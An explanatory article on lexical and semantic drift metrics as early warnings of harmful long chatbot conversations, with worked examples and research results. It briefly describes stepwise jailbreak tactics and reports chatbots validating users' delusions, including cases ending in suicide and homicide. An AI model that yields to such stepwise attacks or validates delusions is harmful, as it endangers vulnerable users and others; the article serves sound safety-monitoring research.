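# Lexical drift metrics as early warnings of harmful long conversations

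## What are lexical drift metrics, and which harms are they meant to catch?

Lexical drift metrics measure how the wording or meaning of a conversation changes as it goes on. Software computes them from the text with word counts, word lists or a small language model. They are meant to catch long chatbot conversations that go wrong so gradually that no single message looks alarming. If the metrics changed in a recognisable way before the harm, a service could step in in time to help.

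Ordinary safety filters are bad at catching harm that builds up over a long conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) points out that most of them score one user message and its reply, then block the pair or let it through. *PsychoPass* (2026), a study of the paths that multi-turn attacks on chatbots follow, also treats classifiers that judge each message by itself as the dominant defence in deployed systems. Meta's Llama Guard and the open-weight Qwen3Guard are exceptions, since both can take earlier turns into account.

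Mishra and colleagues define the gap formally. Suppose a filter gives each turn a risk score g between 0 and 1, and acts when g reaches a threshold τ. A conversation shows what they call conversational risk accumulation if it violates a policy as a whole, g stays below τ at every turn, and some other score G, which is also based on the history, reaches its own threshold θ. The last condition excludes any conversation whose harm builds up without a trace in the text, and some of the harms that worry clinicians may build up this way.

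A drift metric is a candidate for G, or for one ingredient of it. Take lexical diversity, in its simplest form the share of distinct words among all words. A user opens with "I want to plan a trip to Rome in May": ten words, nine of them distinct, so 0.9. Fifty turns later the same user writes "you know it is true, you know it is real, you know": twelve words, six distinct, so 0.5. The fall from 0.9 to 0.5 is the drift, and the calculation needs no information about what "it" is. (Two messages this short prove nothing. A usable metric would pool many of them.)

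"Lexical" is a loose label, because some of these metrics track mood or meaning instead of vocabulary. A sentiment trajectory is a sequence of positive or negative scores, one for each message. Metrics that track meaning use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces for each text, placing texts with similar meaning close together. Anchor distance measures how far the current turn (one user message and the reply to it) is from the opening of the conversation, and step distance measures how far each turn is from the next.

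### Three harms and their moments of onset

A warning is early only if it comes before some event, and only some of the harms that researchers have studied involve such an event.

Research on early warning began with hostility between people, where the harmful event is easy to identify. In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) tried to predict whether an initially civil discussion between Wikipedia editors would end in a personal attack, based on its first comment and reply. Such attacks harm the targeted editor and also the wider community, because they undermine people's ability to contribute. The researchers counted a conversation as harmful only if all three annotators judged its last comment to be a personal attack on someone else in the discussion. Other annotators then checked that everything before it was civil, so the onset of harm is a single timestamped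 comment. The task is still hard, and people who guessed the outcome were right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. No chatbot takes part in these discussions, so applying the findings to chatbots requires inference.

In a stepwise attack, a user who intends harm seeks forbidden content, such as instructions for something dangerous, through a series of requests that each look acceptable. The people at risk are those the user might later harm with it. Mishra and colleagues describe several variants. A user can split a prohibited procedure into innocent technical questions, or keep rephrasing a refused request as "hypothetical" or "for research" until the refusals soften. A user can also collect harmless facts about a person one at a time until together they identify or expose that person.

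The harmful event is the reply that supplies the forbidden material. When the chatbot first refuses and later gives in, a reader can usually identify the turn. If the user collects the material in fragments, the onset of harm is the turn at which the user has enough of them, and two careful readers might disagree about which turn that is. Mishra and colleagues avoid this problem by building a test set of 1,200 synthetic eight-turn conversations with the onset marked. This makes it possible to count how many turns a detector needs, though the attacks are generated from templates.

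The hardest case is the delusional spiral, in which user and chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs over a long exchange, often with growing distress. Spirals can harm the user and sometimes other people. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) describe a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. They also describe a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself after months in which the chatbot appeared to validate his belief that she was poisoning and watching him.

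These cases end in an event, but the harm begins long before it. Morrin and colleagues, most of them psychiatrists or clinical researchers, argue that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. Lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people can all set in while the text contains nothing a filter would flag. To measure how early an alarm is, a researcher has to choose an event to compare it with, and that choice can decide whether the alarm counts as early or late. If a chatbot first endorses a delusion at turn 150, an alarm sounds at turn 200 and the user reaches a crisis at turn 900, the alarm is 50 turns late relative to the endorsement and 700 turns early relative to the crisis.

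The data make this worse because the main collection of such conversations, in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), contains no unharmed users on whom a detector could raise a false alarm. The logs come from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use, and the researchers dropped those that showed no evidence of delusions, which was sensible for their purpose.

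### How the idea reached chatbots

People noticed that long chatbot conversations wander soon after the products became public. In February 2023, a week after launching its chatbot in preview, Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could "become repetitive", or that users could provoke it into replies out of line with "our designed tone". Microsoft explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. The day after the post appeared, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published an account of a disturbing session with the chatbot. Morrin and colleagues note that the boundary-violating material came late in that session.

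Microsoft's remedy, announced in a second post also headed *The new Bing & Edge*, was to cap chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day. Once a session reached its cap, the user had to clear the context and start again. The company said that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The number of turns is a crude measure, and a cap ends every long conversation, including the harmless ones. That was tolerable for a search engine but would be much less so for a tutor, a coding assistant or a companion app. Drift metrics appeal partly because they might single out the long conversations that are going wrong.

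In a letter to *World Psychiatry*, *Do generative AI chatbots increase psychosis risk?*, psychiatrists Keshavan, Torous and Yassin (2026) call for "mandatory psycholinguistic filters that monitor and detect prolonged circular dialogue", along with self-harm or persecutory content. They propose combining the filters with referral to humans or forced time-outs, capping session length, and handing users over to licensed professionals when risk crosses a threshold. The letter does not define "circular", name a statistic, specify a threshold or report a test. Low lexical diversity or a short step distance would be natural ways to measure circularity, but this is an inference from the letter's wording.

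Other clinical proposals focus on the content of delusions rather than on drift. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a 2025 commentary, recommends detectors or fine-tuned classifiers for the linguistic markers of particular delusions, such as grandiosity or persecution. Detecting these markers would switch the chatbot into a safety mode. The narrative review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* suggests training future models to recognise four delusional themes. Such systems would try to identify what the user believes, whereas a drift metric detects only that the conversation has shifted or stopped shifting.

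### The appeal, and the main doubt

The most obvious attraction of lexical drift metrics is that they need little computation. The main alternative is an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to read a conversation and rate it. Mishra and colleagues object that such a judge has to process the full transcript and, in their set-up, depends on another company's service. The work also grows quickly with length if the judge rereads everything after each turn. Over a 100-turn conversation, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 turns of text, while a running word count processes 100. Caching earlier work or checking only occasionally would narrow the gap, but counting words would still take far less computation.

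Simple statistics are also easy to inspect. If lexical diversity has dropped, an operator can list the words that keep recurring and see whether the alarm makes sense. Embeddings are harder to inspect, because a distance of 0.7 doesn't show what changed. And the operator can act on a simple statistic without reading the conversation closely. The software still has to process the text, but the service could keep a few figures per turn so that staff don't have to read intimate messages unless there is an alarm.

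The main reason to doubt these metrics is that a conversation can change without becoming harmful. In *ConvoDrift* (2026), a dataset in which users ask a model to restyle its replies, word overlap between successive replies falls when the user requests a new tone, but the meaning stays much the same. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), vocabulary narrows and the topic drifts steadily from the opening, with no harm involved. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) measured anchor distance in people's spoken conversations with a chatbot and found that the people moved further than the model did. An alarm that responds to any of these changes will go off in ordinary use.

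A conversation can also be harmful without changing. If someone arrives with a fixed persecutory belief and discusses nothing else for a month, the anchor distance will stay small. Proposed detectors for stepwise attacks flag conversations that move away from their stated purpose, while those for circular dialogue flag conversations that make no progress. A designer therefore has to decide in advance which harm a metric is meant to catch and whether high or low drift counts as bad.

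Morrin and colleagues also object that two people can write similar sentences in very different states of mind. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least, and some whose thoughts seem completely detached from reality pose no danger to anyone. This objection applies to every method that relies only on text, including an expensive LLM judge.

### How to score an early warning

Suppose a service runs a detector on 1,000 conversations, of which 50 are harmful. The figures are imaginary and chosen for easy arithmetic.

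| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful conversations that trigger an alarm, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that trigger one, 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 40 of 135, or about 30%. Most of the detector's alarms are therefore false, even though it catches 80% of harmful conversations and flags only 10% of harmless ones.

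Precision depends on how common the harm is. If the same detector is run on 500 harmful and 500 harmless conversations, it raises 400 correct alarms and 50 false ones, a precision of 89%. Many research datasets have this even split. *Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019), a study of the same kind of hostile discussions, lists the even split as a practical limitation of its results, because real derailments are relatively rare.

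AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold or on the mix of harmful and harmless conversations. It is the share of pairs, each made of one harmful and one harmless conversation, in which the harmful one scores higher. With 50 harmful and 950 harmless conversations, there are 47,500 pairs. If the harmful one scores higher in 41,800 of them, the AUROC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but an operator can't use it alone to work out how many false alarms to expect, and a flaw in the data can inflate it. In CoSafe, a collection of attack conversations that Mishra and colleagues examined, every positive example has three user turns and every negative example has one, so a detector that only counts turns scores 1.0. This is a length confound, meaning that the detector appears to succeed only because the two groups differ in length.

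None of these figures measures warning time, the number of turns between the alarm and the harm. A live conversation can end or go wrong at any point, so the detector has to make a new prediction after every message. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil count an alarm as correct only if it comes before the attack. If 10 of the 40 correct alarms in the table came too late, recall under their rule would fall from 80% to 60% and precision from 30% to 22%.

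How much warning is enough depends on who has to act on it, and how early human moderators would need an alarm is still an open question. In an eight-turn stepwise attack, the longest possible warning is seven turns, perhaps a few minutes, and only an automatic response could use it. Spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, which could leave time for a person to read the log and decide what to do.

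## How is each statistic computed, and what does it respond to?

Two invented chats show how the statistics work and where they go wrong. In the maths chat, the user writes, in order: (1) "Can you explain why the square root of two is irrational?"; (2) "Does the same proof work for three?"; (3) "Good, I think I found a shorter proof"; (4) "This is great, my proof works for every number"; (5) "My proof is good, and a great proof can break every code"; and (6) "It is a great proof, a great discovery, and my proof will change the world".

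In the recipe chat, the user asks "How long should I simmer the tomato sauce for a lasagne?", then "Does the same sauce work for ravioli?", and adds "Good, I think I found a shorter recipe". After the chatbot mentions Bologna, the user switches to travel, asking "Bologna sounds great, which train goes there from Milan?" and then writing "The early train is good, and a great hotel is near it". The user's last message is "It is a great hotel, a great city, and my sister will join the trip".

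Each user writes 62 words, and only the maths chat would worry a reader. Most of the calculations leave out the chatbot's replies to keep the arithmetic short.

### Vocabulary

Linguists call the share of distinct words the type-token ratio, V / N, where V is the number of distinct words and N is the total number of words. *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (Labbé, Labbé and Savoy, 2026) gives the example "I saw a man with a saw", in which the verb and the tool count as one word because they are spelled the same. The maths chat has 37 distinct words out of 62, a ratio of 0.60, and the recipe chat has 41 out of 62, a ratio of 0.66.

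The ratio's major weakness is that it falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur and new ones become rarer. A text with 40 distinct words out of 50 scores 0.80. If the same writer continues in the same style and reaches 120 distinct words out of 300, the score is 0.40. In a lesson on the text-analysis platform Voyant Tools, Gutiérrez De la Torre (2019) lists ratios for George Washington's speeches to Congress, including 0.462 for the shortest, at 848 words, and 0.338 for one of 2,864 words. A monitor that recomputed the ratio over the whole conversation after every turn would therefore report a shrinking vocabulary in almost every chat.

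Comparing equal amounts of text removes most of the effect of length. The first three messages of the maths chat have 23 distinct words out of 26, a ratio of 0.88, and the last three have 21 out of 36, a ratio of 0.58. Part of that fall comes from the extra ten words. The first 26 words of the last three messages include 16 distinct words, a ratio of 0.62, so most of the fall remains. At equal lengths, the recipe chat's ratio falls from 0.77 to 0.69.

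Length can also hide a difference. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (Khan, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) compared 199 remarks by human project managers with remarks that a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote for the same points in the meetings. The model's remarks were longer, averaging 38.5 words against 23.5. The model scored slightly higher on one measure that combined type-token ratio, word length and the density of names, with an effect size r of 0.288, where 0 means no consistent difference. Among the 73 pairs of similar length, r rose to 0.807. Those pairs may be unusual in other ways, but unequal lengths had clearly distorted the comparison.

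Several formulas are meant to correct for length. One is the corrected type-token ratio, V / √(2N), which *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) applies to model output. It gives 4.0 for the 50-word text above and 4.9 for the 300-word text, so diversity appears to rise by this measure but fall by the plain ratio.

The moving-average type-token ratio, or MATTR, is the average of the plain ratios for words 1 to 50, 2 to 51, 3 to 52 and so on. Every window has the same length, which is why *MATTR User Manual* (Covington, 2007) could describe the method as independent of text length and free of statistical assumptions. Updating it takes little computation, since each new word adds one entry to the window and removes one. *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)* (2025) calls the index an excellent choice for evaluating fluctuations, a task close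 to drift monitoring.

The averaging is a drawback in live use because words near either end of a text fall into fewer windows than words in the middle. With ten words and a window of four, the newest word counts once and a middle word four times, so the average gives the least weight to what the user has just written. A live monitor should track the latest window instead, and the average should be used for finished conversations.

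MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity, is the average number of words a text runs before it becomes repetitive. The software reads word by word until the type-token ratio drops to 0.72, counts one stretch, and starts again from the next word. Leftover words at the end count as a fraction of a stretch, according to how far their ratio has fallen from 1 towards 0.72. The software divides the number of words by the number of stretches, repeats the calculation from the last word to the first, and takes the mean of the two results. MTLD was the only index tested that did not vary with text length in the validation study, *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D* (2010).

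MTLD still needs a reasonable amount of text. When the maths chat is read forwards, the first stretch ends at word 42. The remaining 20 words end at a ratio of 0.80 and count as 0.71 of a stretch, so the score is 62 / 1.71, or 36. When it is read backwards, the first two stretches are 23 and 14 words long, and the score is 27. Reversing the text changes the score by a quarter, so the score is not very informative for a text this short. *PSI-Bench* (2026), which evaluates simulated patients with depression, applies MTLD only to conversations with at least 100 words from the patient, a length some users need many turns to reach.

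Changes of topic would affect these statistics even after a perfect correction for length. Some corrections estimate how many distinct words a random sample of the text would contain. Labbé and colleagues tried this on US presidential debates and found that it overestimated vocabulary, by more than 10% midway through one of Donald Trump's debates. This happens because words cluster by subject, as names of countries do when the talk turns to foreign policy. A change of subject therefore brings in new words even if the speaker's habits stay the same. *Lexical Diversity, Lexical Sophistication, and Predictability for Speech in Multiple Listening Conditions* lists more switches between topics among the features of diverse speech, along with less repetition and more words for the same concept. In the recipe chat, for example, talk of trains and hotels adds new words.

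High diversity does not mean that all is well either. *Measurement of Lexical Diversity in Children’s Spoken Language* found that children with an expressive language disorder had higher type-token ratios than typically developing children. It also found that MATTR, despite its correction for length, was heavily confounded with other aspects of language development. Both findings concern young children's speech, but they are a reason to be cautious about inferring a speaker's state of mind from a diversity score.

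Word entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its words. It is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each distinct word's share of the text. The opening of the maths chat has 11 words, all different, and an entropy of 3.46. The last message repeats "a", "great" and "proof", but its entropy is slightly higher, at 3.51, because it is four words longer. Dividing by log₂ N, the maximum entropy for a text of N words, gives 1.00 for the opening and 0.90 for the last message, so the repetitive message now scores lower. This makes single messages easier to compare, but the result still depends partly on length.

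Lexical density is the number of content words divided by N. Content words are nouns, names, adjectives, verbs and adverbs; the rest are articles, pronouns, prepositions and auxiliaries. The maths user's last message has seven content words out of 15 ("great" and "proof" twice each, plus "discovery", "change" and "world"), a density of 0.47. The recipe user's last message also has seven out of 15. Lexical density responds to how much information a text contains, so it can be as high for a holiday plan as for a delusion.

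The calculation needs either a list of grammatical words or software that labels parts of speech, and the two may disagree. If "is" counts as a verb, both messages move from 0.47 to 0.53. *An investigation into language complexity of World-of-Warcraft game-external texts* (2015) notes that researchers also disagree about how to classify some adverbs, and that a phrase such as "turn up" may combine a content word with a grammatical one. These choices matter because the range is narrow. Labbé and colleagues report that the averages for all US presidents run from 41.5% to 50.3%.

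Target-vocabulary density is the only measure in this family that depends on what the words are about. A designer lists the target words, and the software divides the number of matches by N. If the list for grandiose beliefs contains "discovery", "change" and "world", the maths user's last message scores 3 / 15, or 0.20, and the recipe user's scores 0. But a harmless request like "Can you help me change the world map on my slide?" scores 0.18. The list also misses anyone who expresses the belief in other words.

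A word list can measure something other than what it is named for, as Khan and colleagues found with a list of empathy words and hedges (words that soften a claim). The human managers scored higher than the model, even though their remarks contained only 3 empathy words and the model's contained 30. Most of the listed words were hedges, with 116 from the managers and 94 from the model. The median score was zero for both groups because most remarks contained no listed word. Scores for single turns will usually be just as sparse.

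These statistics have inconsistent names, so comparing studies requires checking their formulas. Voyant Tools uses "vocabulary density" for the type-token ratio, and Gutiérrez De la Torre also calls that ratio "lexical density". According to the documentation of LexicalRichness, a Python module for these measures, people use "lexical density" and "lexical diversity" interchangeably. A reported fall in "density" could mean more repetition, fewer content words or fewer matches with a list of worrying terms.

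### Sentiment

VADER, which Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built for social media, is a widely used tool for scoring the messages in a sentiment trajectory. It contains more than 7,500 words, abbreviations and emoticons, each with a value from −4 to +4 that averages ten people's ratings. "Good" is worth 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. Five rules adjust these values. Exclamation marks, capitals and words such as "extremely" strengthen them, words such as "marginally" weaken them, and a negation reverses their sign. The word "but" halves the values before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5.

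The software adds up the adjusted values to get a sum x, then scales it to between −1 and 1. The version in the Python library NLTK uses the formula x / √(x² + 15). "Great" alone scores 3.1 / √(3.1² + 15), or 0.62. "The food here is great, but the service is horrible" has a sum of 1.55 − 3.75 = −2.2 and scores −0.49. Hutto and Gilbert treat scores above 0.05 as positive and scores below −0.05 as negative.

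Suppose that "good" and "great" are the only listed words in the two chats. Both then have the trajectory 0, 0, 0.44, 0.62, 0.79, 0.85. Three numbers commonly summarise such a sequence:

- The slope of the best-fitting straight line is Σ(t − t̄)(sₜ − s̄) / Σ(t − t̄)², where t is the turn, sₜ its score, and t̄ and s̄ are the averages. Here it is 0.19 per turn.
- The variance, the average squared distance from the mean score, is 0.12. It can pick up mood swings that leave the slope almost flat.
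- The largest change between neighbouring turns is 0.44, at turn 3, where the user first writes "good". This measure is the quickest to react and the easiest to upset with one odd message.

All three are the same for the two chats, and both users seem to be getting happier. An alarm for worsening mood would not go off for the maths user, whose enthusiasm is part of the problem, and one for rising enthusiasm would also go off for the traveller.

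On tweets, VADER's scores correlated at 0.881 with the average of 20 human raters, close to the 0.888 for a single rater. Hutto and Gilbert report that it processed a collection in a fraction of a second, while a trained machine-learning model took tens of minutes. Chat messages can be much longer than tweets, though, and the formula adds up the ratings of every listed word. A message that contains "okay" ten times, at 0.9 each, scores 0.92, far above a single "great". If users write longer messages as they grow more involved, their trajectory can therefore steepen without any change of mood. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging would reduce this effect.

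Negation causes some of the errors. VADER checks the three words before a sentiment word, which by Hutto and Gilbert's count catches nearly 90% of the negations that reverse its meaning. In "I don't believe anyone who tells me it is good", the negation is outside that range, so the message counts as positive. Irony is harder to detect. NLTK's version lists seven fixed idioms, including "yeah right" at −2, but "great" still raises the score of "Oh great, another lecture". Words with several senses also cause errors, such as Hutto and Gilbert's example "catch", which is negative when it means a hidden problem in a contract but neutral when it means fish for sale.

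Fiction and history cause a different kind of error, because the scores may be accurate for the text but misleading about the person. A novelist who spends an evening writing a murder scene with a chatbot will produce a steep fall in sentiment scores, as will a long chat about a historical massacre. A better sentiment model would handle negation and some irony, but it would still correctly score the murder scene as negative.

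### Semantic distance

The software measures how far a conversation has moved by turning each text into a list of numbers, or vector, and comparing the vectors. The usual measure is cosine distance, 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|), where a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. The distance is 0 for vectors that point in the same direction and 1 for vectors at right angles.

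The older way to build the vectors is TF-IDF, which uses one number for each word in the collection. In Voyant's version, a word's weight is its share of the text multiplied by log₁₀(D / d), where D is the number of texts and d is the number that contain the word. If the collection is the six messages of the maths chat, "proof" appears in five of them and gets a weight of only 0.01 in the last. "Discovery" appears only once, in the last message, and gets 0.05 there, so distinctive words dominate. A live service should take d from a fixed reference collection, because otherwise every new message would change the weights of words in earlier messages.

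TF-IDF takes little more computation than counting words, but it puts any two texts with no words in common at the maximum distance of 1, whatever they mean. If grammatical words are left out, the first and last messages share no words in either the maths chat or the recipe chat, so both chats score 1. A question about "physicians" and a follow-up about "doctors" would also score 1 if they had no other words in common.

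Sentence embeddings are meant to solve this by representing each text's meaning as a few hundred numbers, which a small language model called an encoder produces. This takes more computing power, but still a modest amount. Khan and colleagues extracted all their features, including embeddings, on a laptop with 4 GB of graphics memory, and needed a larger cloud processor only to generate the Llama replies. Encoders of this size cut off long input, so the end of a long message may not affect its embedding.

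Real embedding dimensions have no tidy labels, but an example with made-up labels shows what the distances can and cannot reveal. Each turn of the maths chat gets one number for mathematics and one for world-changing importance, and each turn of the recipe chat gets one for cooking and one for travel. All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. At turn 6 the cosine is 1 × 0.28 + 0 × 0.96 = 0.28, so the anchor distance is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72.

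| Turn | Maths chat (maths, importance) | Anchor distance | Step distance | Recipe chat (cooking, travel) | Anchor distance | Step distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | – | (1, 0) | 0 | – |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.04 | 0.040 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.20 | 0.064 | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.72 | 0.720 |
| 5 | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.40 | 0.040 | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.72 | 0 |
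| 6 | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.72 | 0.064 | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.72 | 0 |

Both chats end at an anchor distance of 0.72, so each has moved equally far from its own beginning. But when all four numbers are put into one vector, the two endings have nothing in common and are at the maximum distance of 1 from each other. Anchor distance measures how far a conversation has moved, but not in which direction. To recover the direction, a designer would have to compare each turn with examples of grandiose claims, which would make the metric much closer to a content classifier.

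Step distance differs between the two chats, but it would flag the harmless one, because the cook jumps from ravioli to train times in one message while the mathematician moves a little at a time. The pattern could easily be reversed if the cook moved gradually from regional dishes to restaurants to hotels and the other user announced a discovery without any lead-up. Some proposed detectors of stepwise attacks also measure the shape of the conversation's whole path.

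Cumulative distance, the sum of all the steps, understates movement made in many small steps, which is the kind a detector of gradual harm needs to catch. It is 0.72 for the recipe chat but only 0.208 for the maths chat, although both go from the same kind of start to the same kind of end. The totals differ because halving a small angle between two vectors cuts their cosine distance to about a quarter. Adding up the angles instead gives both chats a total of 74 degrees. Any such total still grows with the number of turns, which brings back the length confound unless the designer divides by the number of steps.

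The designer also has to choose the anchor. A conversation that opens with "Hi, can you help me with something?" will be far from its opening as soon as it has a subject. The average of the first few turns, or a statement of the task if there is one, is a steadier anchor. Starting a new session also resets the anchor. If the maths user starts a new chat at turn 4, the anchor becomes (0.80, 0.60), and the distance at the end is 0.20 instead of 0.72. Someone who returns to the same idea every evening could therefore show little drift in each session.

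Each statistic also depends on how much text is compared, and whose. A message such as "ok thanks" gives an embedding with little relation to the subject, so monitors often pool several turns. Khan and colleagues compared each remark with the preceding five turns, up to 180 words. A wider window gives a steadier score but takes longer to register a change. A long reply can outweigh a short message from the user if the vectors combine both speakers, but vectors that cover only the user leave out the turn at which the chatbot starts to agree. Keeping a series for each speaker takes little extra work and shows whose language shifted first.

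(Not everything called drift is a distance between texts. In *Drift No More?* (2025), it is mainly how far a model's behaviour diverges from that of a reference model, which the transcript alone cannot show.)

### Word overlap and convergence

Counting the words that neighbouring turns share is a way to compare them with less computation. Jaccard overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. The last two messages of the maths chat share six distinct words out of 17, an overlap of 0.35. The recipe chat has seven out of 17, or 0.41. Much of this overlap comes from "is", "a" and "and". Counting only content words gives 0.25 for the maths chat and 0.22 for the recipe chat, which reverses their order.

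*ConvoDrift*, the dataset of restyled replies, measures how much wording can change while meaning stays the same. Each conversation has six turns and concerns one piece of writing, such as an email or a tweet. Average Jaccard overlap between consecutive replies was 0.550 when the user didn't ask for a change of tone and 0.369 when the user did. For LinkedIn posts, it fell from 0.624 to 0.342. Embeddings changed much less. Average cosine similarity to the first reply was 0.890 over all turns and 0.852 at the last turn, which correspond to anchor distances of 0.11 and 0.15.

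The evidence is a little weaker than it looks because a model generated the conversations under instructions to preserve the meaning, and the researchers did not calculate semantic similarity separately for the turns with a change of tone. Similarity also varies with the type of text. Between the first and last replies, it was 0.912 for business emails and 0.774 for quotes and wishes, so a single threshold would be too lax for emails or too strict for quotes and wishes.

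Some of the variation in wording comes from the model's random choices. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent the same prompts to two models repeatedly. At a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words), answers to an identical prompt had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.52 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0, the figures were 0.89 and 0.97. A service that changed this setting could therefore shift its drift statistics even if its users did not change. Nicholson also points to the opposite error, in which a small change in wording greatly changes the meaning.

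That error matters most for convergence, the tendency of user and chatbot to adopt each other's words. One measure is the share of a reply's distinct words that the user has just used. Suppose the chatbot answers the maths user's last message with "Your proof is a great discovery". Five of its six words come from the user's message, so it scores 83%. The reply that might help, "Your proof is not a great discovery", still scores 71%. A friendly answer to the traveller, "It is a great city for a trip", scores 86%.

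Good answers normally reuse the words of the question, so a high overlap between a user's messages and the replies means little by itself. A rise over many turns would be more interesting, particularly if it exceeded the overlap between the user's messages and replies to other people on the same subject. The software has to compare each reply with the message before it, and each message with the reply before it, to show who is adapting to whom. Even then, the overlap measures shared wording and doesn't distinguish agreement from a careful rebuttal.

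### Whether different distances agree

Khan and colleagues tested whether different ways of computing semantic distance give roughly the same answer, as they should if it is a single property of a conversation. They applied each method to the same 199 pairs of remarks to see whether the human or the model strayed further from the preceding discussion.

The humans were much further from the discussion than Llama when distance was measured with the sentence encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (median 0.742 against 0.593, effect size r = 0.644). TF-IDF showed no difference (r = 0.002, p = 0.978). A topic model, which describes each text as a mixture of 15 automatically derived topics and compares the mixtures, gave the opposite result, with Llama further from the discussion (r = 0.703).

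The encoder's result held among pairs of similar length (r = 0.514), and the topic model's held with anything from 5 to 30 topics. Each method gives stable results, though they measure different things. The TF-IDF result may be flat because a remark of 20 or 30 words shares few distinctive words with any discussion, which leaves nearly every pair close to the maximum distance.

The study used one small model and human remarks selected by rules, and none of the meetings was harmful, so it can't show which method would work best as a warning. It does show that a claim that a conversation drifted is incomplete unless it names the representation used to measure the drift. An operator who changes encoders should expect to set every threshold again, and a researcher who reports drift with a single encoder should check the result with a second method.

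### Combining the signals

Every statistic has gaps, so it makes sense to combine several. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, proposes an Intent Drift Score that merges semantic, structural and temporal signals. The score is meant for long tasks, such as tutoring or financial planning, where each step looks correct but the whole gradually departs from what the user wanted. Its computing time grows in proportion to the length of the text. The score's correlation with human ratings was above 0.82, and it identified drift earlier than BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures of word overlap.

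The score is designed never to fall as the conversation grows. This prevents an alarm from repeatedly turning on and off, but it also keeps the score from dropping when a user digresses for three turns and then returns to the task. A long conversation has more opportunities to cross a fixed threshold than a short one, so the length confound needs checking here as well.

A bigger obstacle to using it for safety is that *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* defines drift as departure from the user's intent. By turn 6, the maths user wants to hear that the proof will change the world. A chatbot that agrees is following that intent closely, so its drift score could stay low while the delusion grows. A chatbot that gently steered the user back to the square root of two might get a higher score.

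## How much do harmless long conversations drift?

A drift alarm is useful only if harmful conversations drift differently from harmless ones, so its designer needs to know how far harmless ones drift. Most direct measurements come from language models talking to each other. These conversations are easy to produce at any length, but a person's messages may follow a different pattern.

### Models talking to each other

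*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* studied debates between seven models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Grok 4.1. The models debated each other or copies of themselves for 20 turns, with one message from each side per turn. One side was told to support a proposition and the other to oppose it. The 20 topics ranged from school uniforms and zoos to the death penalty.

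Word entropy fell steadily over the debates and distance from the opening topic kept rising, but the paper shows both trends only as curves. It gives figures for overlap between consecutive turns, measured with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Overlap rose and settled between 0.67 and 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models. For Grok and Claude it rose only from about 0.13 to about 0.2. An overlap threshold that suited Claude would therefore flag nearly every long debate between GPT models.

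The tone changed too. Between the first three turns and the last three, a judge model's average score for agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69 and its score for positivity from 0.16 to 0.48, while hedging fell from 0.39 to 0.10. Some of this change comes from the set-up, since a debate that opens with assigned disagreement has little room to become more hostile. A designer might look for growing warmth and certainty as signs of a delusional spiral, but both also appeared in these harmless debates about zoos.

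Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, ran much longer conversations, in which three copies of a model talked for 1,000 rounds without a topic, task or roles. They did this three times with each of five models. To measure drift, they pooled the text into blocks of 10 rounds and calculated each block's distance from the first block and from the previous one. These are anchor distance and step distance on a larger scale. They also kept a running count of the distinct words used.

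Anchor distance rose early and then levelled off, averaging only 0.192 over the last 500 rounds even though the vocabulary was still growing. The researchers call this combination semantic collapse. It was most striking when they raised the temperature from 0 to 2. The vocabulary of one model, Phi-4, grew to about 36 times its size, while its average anchor distance fell from 0.15 to 0.02. None of the 13 kinds of intervention they tried, including different prompts, mixed groups of models and extra training, reliably widened the range of meaning.

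Kong and colleagues also compared models' conversations with human Reddit threads matched for topic and amount of text. Anchor distance was 0.140 higher on average in the Reddit threads. A baseline built only from models' conversations would therefore probably be too low for people, although a thread with many contributors is a poor match for a conversation between one person and a chatbot.

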